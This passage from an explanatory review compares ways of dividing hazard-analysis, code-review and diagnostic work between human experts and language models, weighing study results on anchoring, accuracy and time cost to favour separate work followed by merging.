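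The formula has no term for false items. It assumes the reviewer keeps every correct item in the draft, and time spent rejecting fabricated hazards affects the result only through the value for attention.

Siddique compares reviewing a draft with three other ways of dividing the work:

| Way of working | Who does what | Illustrative quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | One expert reviews the model's draft | 68% |
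| Separate, then merged | Three experts and the model work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst combines them | 88% |
| Model as clerk | Experts do the analysis; the model formats it, fills in templates and checks references to standards | 84% |
| Expert first | One expert finishes an analysis, then asks the model for gaps | 90% |

The 88% assumes three experts and the 68% assumes one, so the two are not comparable. Three experts reviewing the draft would reach 73%. By the paper's formula for separate work, three experts without the model would reach almost 88%, so the model adds less than 0.2 percentage points. For one expert and the model, the same formula gives 84%, which is below the 85% for the expert alone. This can't be right, since merging a second list cannot remove hazards from the first. The figures conflict because the formula includes blind spots that everyone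 shares, while the 85% does not.

The figure for expert first is easier to follow. The expert misses 15% of the issues. The model could find 65% of those, but it loses 30% of its finds because the expert's list influences it, and the expert accepts 70% of the rest:

$$0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.65 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.90$$

The total can never fall below what the expert finds in the first pass. But the calculation applies only if the expert has the full time for that pass. If a manager shortened it, expecting the model to find what the expert missed, and the expert then found 72% instead of 85%, the total would be 81%.

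### ChatGPT and expert review on four machines

*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) tested ChatGPT with human review on a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. The study followed ISO 12100, a standard for assessing machinery risks. ChatGPT had to identify hazards, suggest protective functions, and rate how reliable each function must be, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest). Experts compared the answers with a published German report on the same machines, then used a second prompt to ask ChatGPT to reassess the risks with specific protective measures in place.

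| Machine and hazard | Published level | ChatGPT's first answer | After the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: crushing | c | d | c |
| Weaving machine: crushing on an unexpected restart | d | d | d |
| Transport vehicle: hitting a worker | d | d | c |
| Printing press: entrapment while the guard is open (speed limit) | d | d | c |

The second prompt corrected one answer but made two others worse. ChatGPT may have rated the risk that remained with the protection working, rather than how reliable the protection had to be. Iyenghar concludes that experts should send further prompts only when necessary. ChatGPT also needed help with the weaving machine. The published analysis names a function that stops the motor from producing torque while someone is working on the machine, and ChatGPT did not name it at first.

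After expert review, all of ChatGPT's answers agreed with the published report, but this was guaranteed because the procedure was to keep correcting ChatGPT until they did. An engineer working on a new machine has no published answers to guide corrections such as returning the vehicle's level to *d*.

The study also provides little evidence about finding hazards. The reported coverage was 90% to 100%, but the prompts had already named the main hazards. For the gate, Iyenghar told ChatGPT to focus on crushing and shearing injuries near the closing position.

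Iyenghar estimates that analysing the gate took 30 minutes with ChatGPT instead of an hour, and analysing the vehicle took about 35 minutes instead of 90. No group of experts analysed the machines without ChatGPT for comparison. The expert panel rated the method 4.95 out of 5 for time efficiency and 4.7 for accuracy, but its members were Iyenghar's colleagues at a safety consultancy.

### A controlled trial in code review

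In code review, as in hazard analysis, the reviewer searches a design for an unknown number of problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 small programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. Twenty-nine developers then wrote 72 reviews, some from scratch, some starting from a GPT-4 review, and some starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written these complete reviews themselves and disguised them as machine output.

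| | From scratch | GPT-4 draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the draft (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |

The GPT-4 draft neither helped nor harmed the search for planted faults. Reviewers working separately from GPT-4 and then merging their findings with its own would have found about 71% of the faults, if the two searches were independent. Part of the gap between that figure and the actual result probably arises because people and GPT-4 find the same easy faults. But reviewers who had a draft also concentrated on the lines it mentioned, much as Siddique's framing mechanism predicts.

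They did report more problems in total, but many of the extra ones were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and the extra problems GPT-4 raised an average of 1.6. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, including one that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

Even the complete draft saved no time, because reviewers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. (The differences in time were not statistically significant.)

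This trial is the closest evidence available, but it was small. Its regression shows that the GPT-4 draft could plausibly have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted fault. A reviewer who finds 50% of the faults alone would therefore find between about 33% and 66% with the draft. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a better draft would have contained more of the faults.

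### Why physicians gained from a model

Medical trials have found clearer benefits. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion on difficult cases. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the next steps. Physicians averaged 75% without the model, 82% when they consulted it after forming their own opinion and 85% when they consulted it before. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant.

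Starting from the model's answer did no harm in this study. This is consistent with Siddique's formula, because GPT-4 alone scored 87%, higher than the physicians, so a physician reviewing its answer was unlikely to do worse than they would unaided. Models have shown no such lead over experts in HAZOP, STPA or FMEA. The scoring also rewarded a few good diagnoses, while a hazard analysis needs a complete list. The 75% came from the answers the second-opinion group gave before seeing the model's, so part of that group's improvement may come from considering the case a second time.

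Other trials had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower. In a third, deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. Whether a model helps seems to depend heavily on how good it is at the task, as the no-harm condition also implies.

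### The case for a flawed second list

A list can be useful even if much of it is wrong. ChatGPT's bad explanations of the water heaters and the Markov chain's radiotherapy items both gave experts useful ideas. ChatGPT also did relatively well at brainstorming in the survey by Collier and colleagues, and brainstorming is the part of an analysis that widens the search. Code review provides some experimental support. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier trial with 85 participants in which existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

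Siddique's formula for reviewing a draft doesn't account for the draft helping the expert find more hazards, because its four mechanisms can only reduce what the expert adds. Suppose the draft in the 20-hazard example reminds the expert of related problems and raises their success rate on the remaining ten from 70% to 80%. The total is then 90%, which is better than merging separate lists. Nobody has measured whether this effect or the narrowing effect is larger in hazard analysis.

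*Culture Clashes*, a paper on language models in safety-critical engineering, warns that engineers may reject a model's output without good reason, as well as rely on it too much. An engineer who has just deleted several silly items may not notice that the next one is right and delete it too.

However, the expert can get all of these benefits without reading the model's list first. A bad explanation can prompt a good idea just as well after the expert has finished searching.

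### Which order of work, and what it costs

Having the expert go first keeps the model from influencing the expert's search, but the model's own search can suffer if it sees the expert's answers. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 published medical cases, with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses, and told them to do their own analysis either way. When the models could see the list, the share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with it rose from 66% to 94%.

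When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Lopez and colleagues told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, and this restored the lost accuracy. These results suggest that in a hazard analysis, a model shown the team's list may be less likely to find hazards the team missed.

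The engineer can easily remedy this by giving the model only the system description, in a new conversation, and merging the lists afterwards. The model can then check the merged list and suggest what is still missing.

The costs depend mostly on the expert's time. Suppose an analysis takes an expert ten hours, the model returns 30 items, and each item takes two minutes to check:

| Order of work | Expert's time | Main risk |
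|---|---|---|
| Model first | 1 hour of checking, plus however long the expert keeps searching | The expert searches less, or only near the model's items |
| Expert first, and the model sees the list | 10 hours, plus 2 minutes for each suggested addition | The model follows the expert's list |
| Separate, then merged | 10 hours, plus about 1 hour to match and check all 30 items | More duplicates and false items to sort out |

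Running the model first is the only order that can save much time, and only if the expert searches for less than nine hours. But shortening the search is also one of the main ways to miss hazards. The other two orders take a little longer than working alone, and the extra time stays small only if the expert deletes or repairs bad items and moves on, instead of coaching the model for two hours as Thomas did.

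Tufano and colleagues recommend using an automated review only after the manual one, and accept that this will not save time. Crupi (2026) reaches the same conclusion about code review, after finding that about 40% of a model's additional comments pointed to meaningful problems. At two minutes per comment, finding each useful one takes about five minutes, which would be very well worth the time if it revealed a hazard that a team had missed.

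On this evidence, the safest choice for a team that wants to find more hazards is to have the expert and the model work separately, then merge their results. A team that mainly wants to save time could use the model to format the worksheet and check references, as long as the expert chooses which hazards to include in it.

A trial in hazard analysis could settle much of this, and it could adapt the design of *Beyond Automation* (2026). That study paired 40 security testers by experience, randomly gave one member of each pair a language model, and let everyone test the same system for eight hours. It used fixed rules to decide which findings were distinct and how severe they were. A version for safety engineers would need a third group that sees the model's list only after finishing its own.
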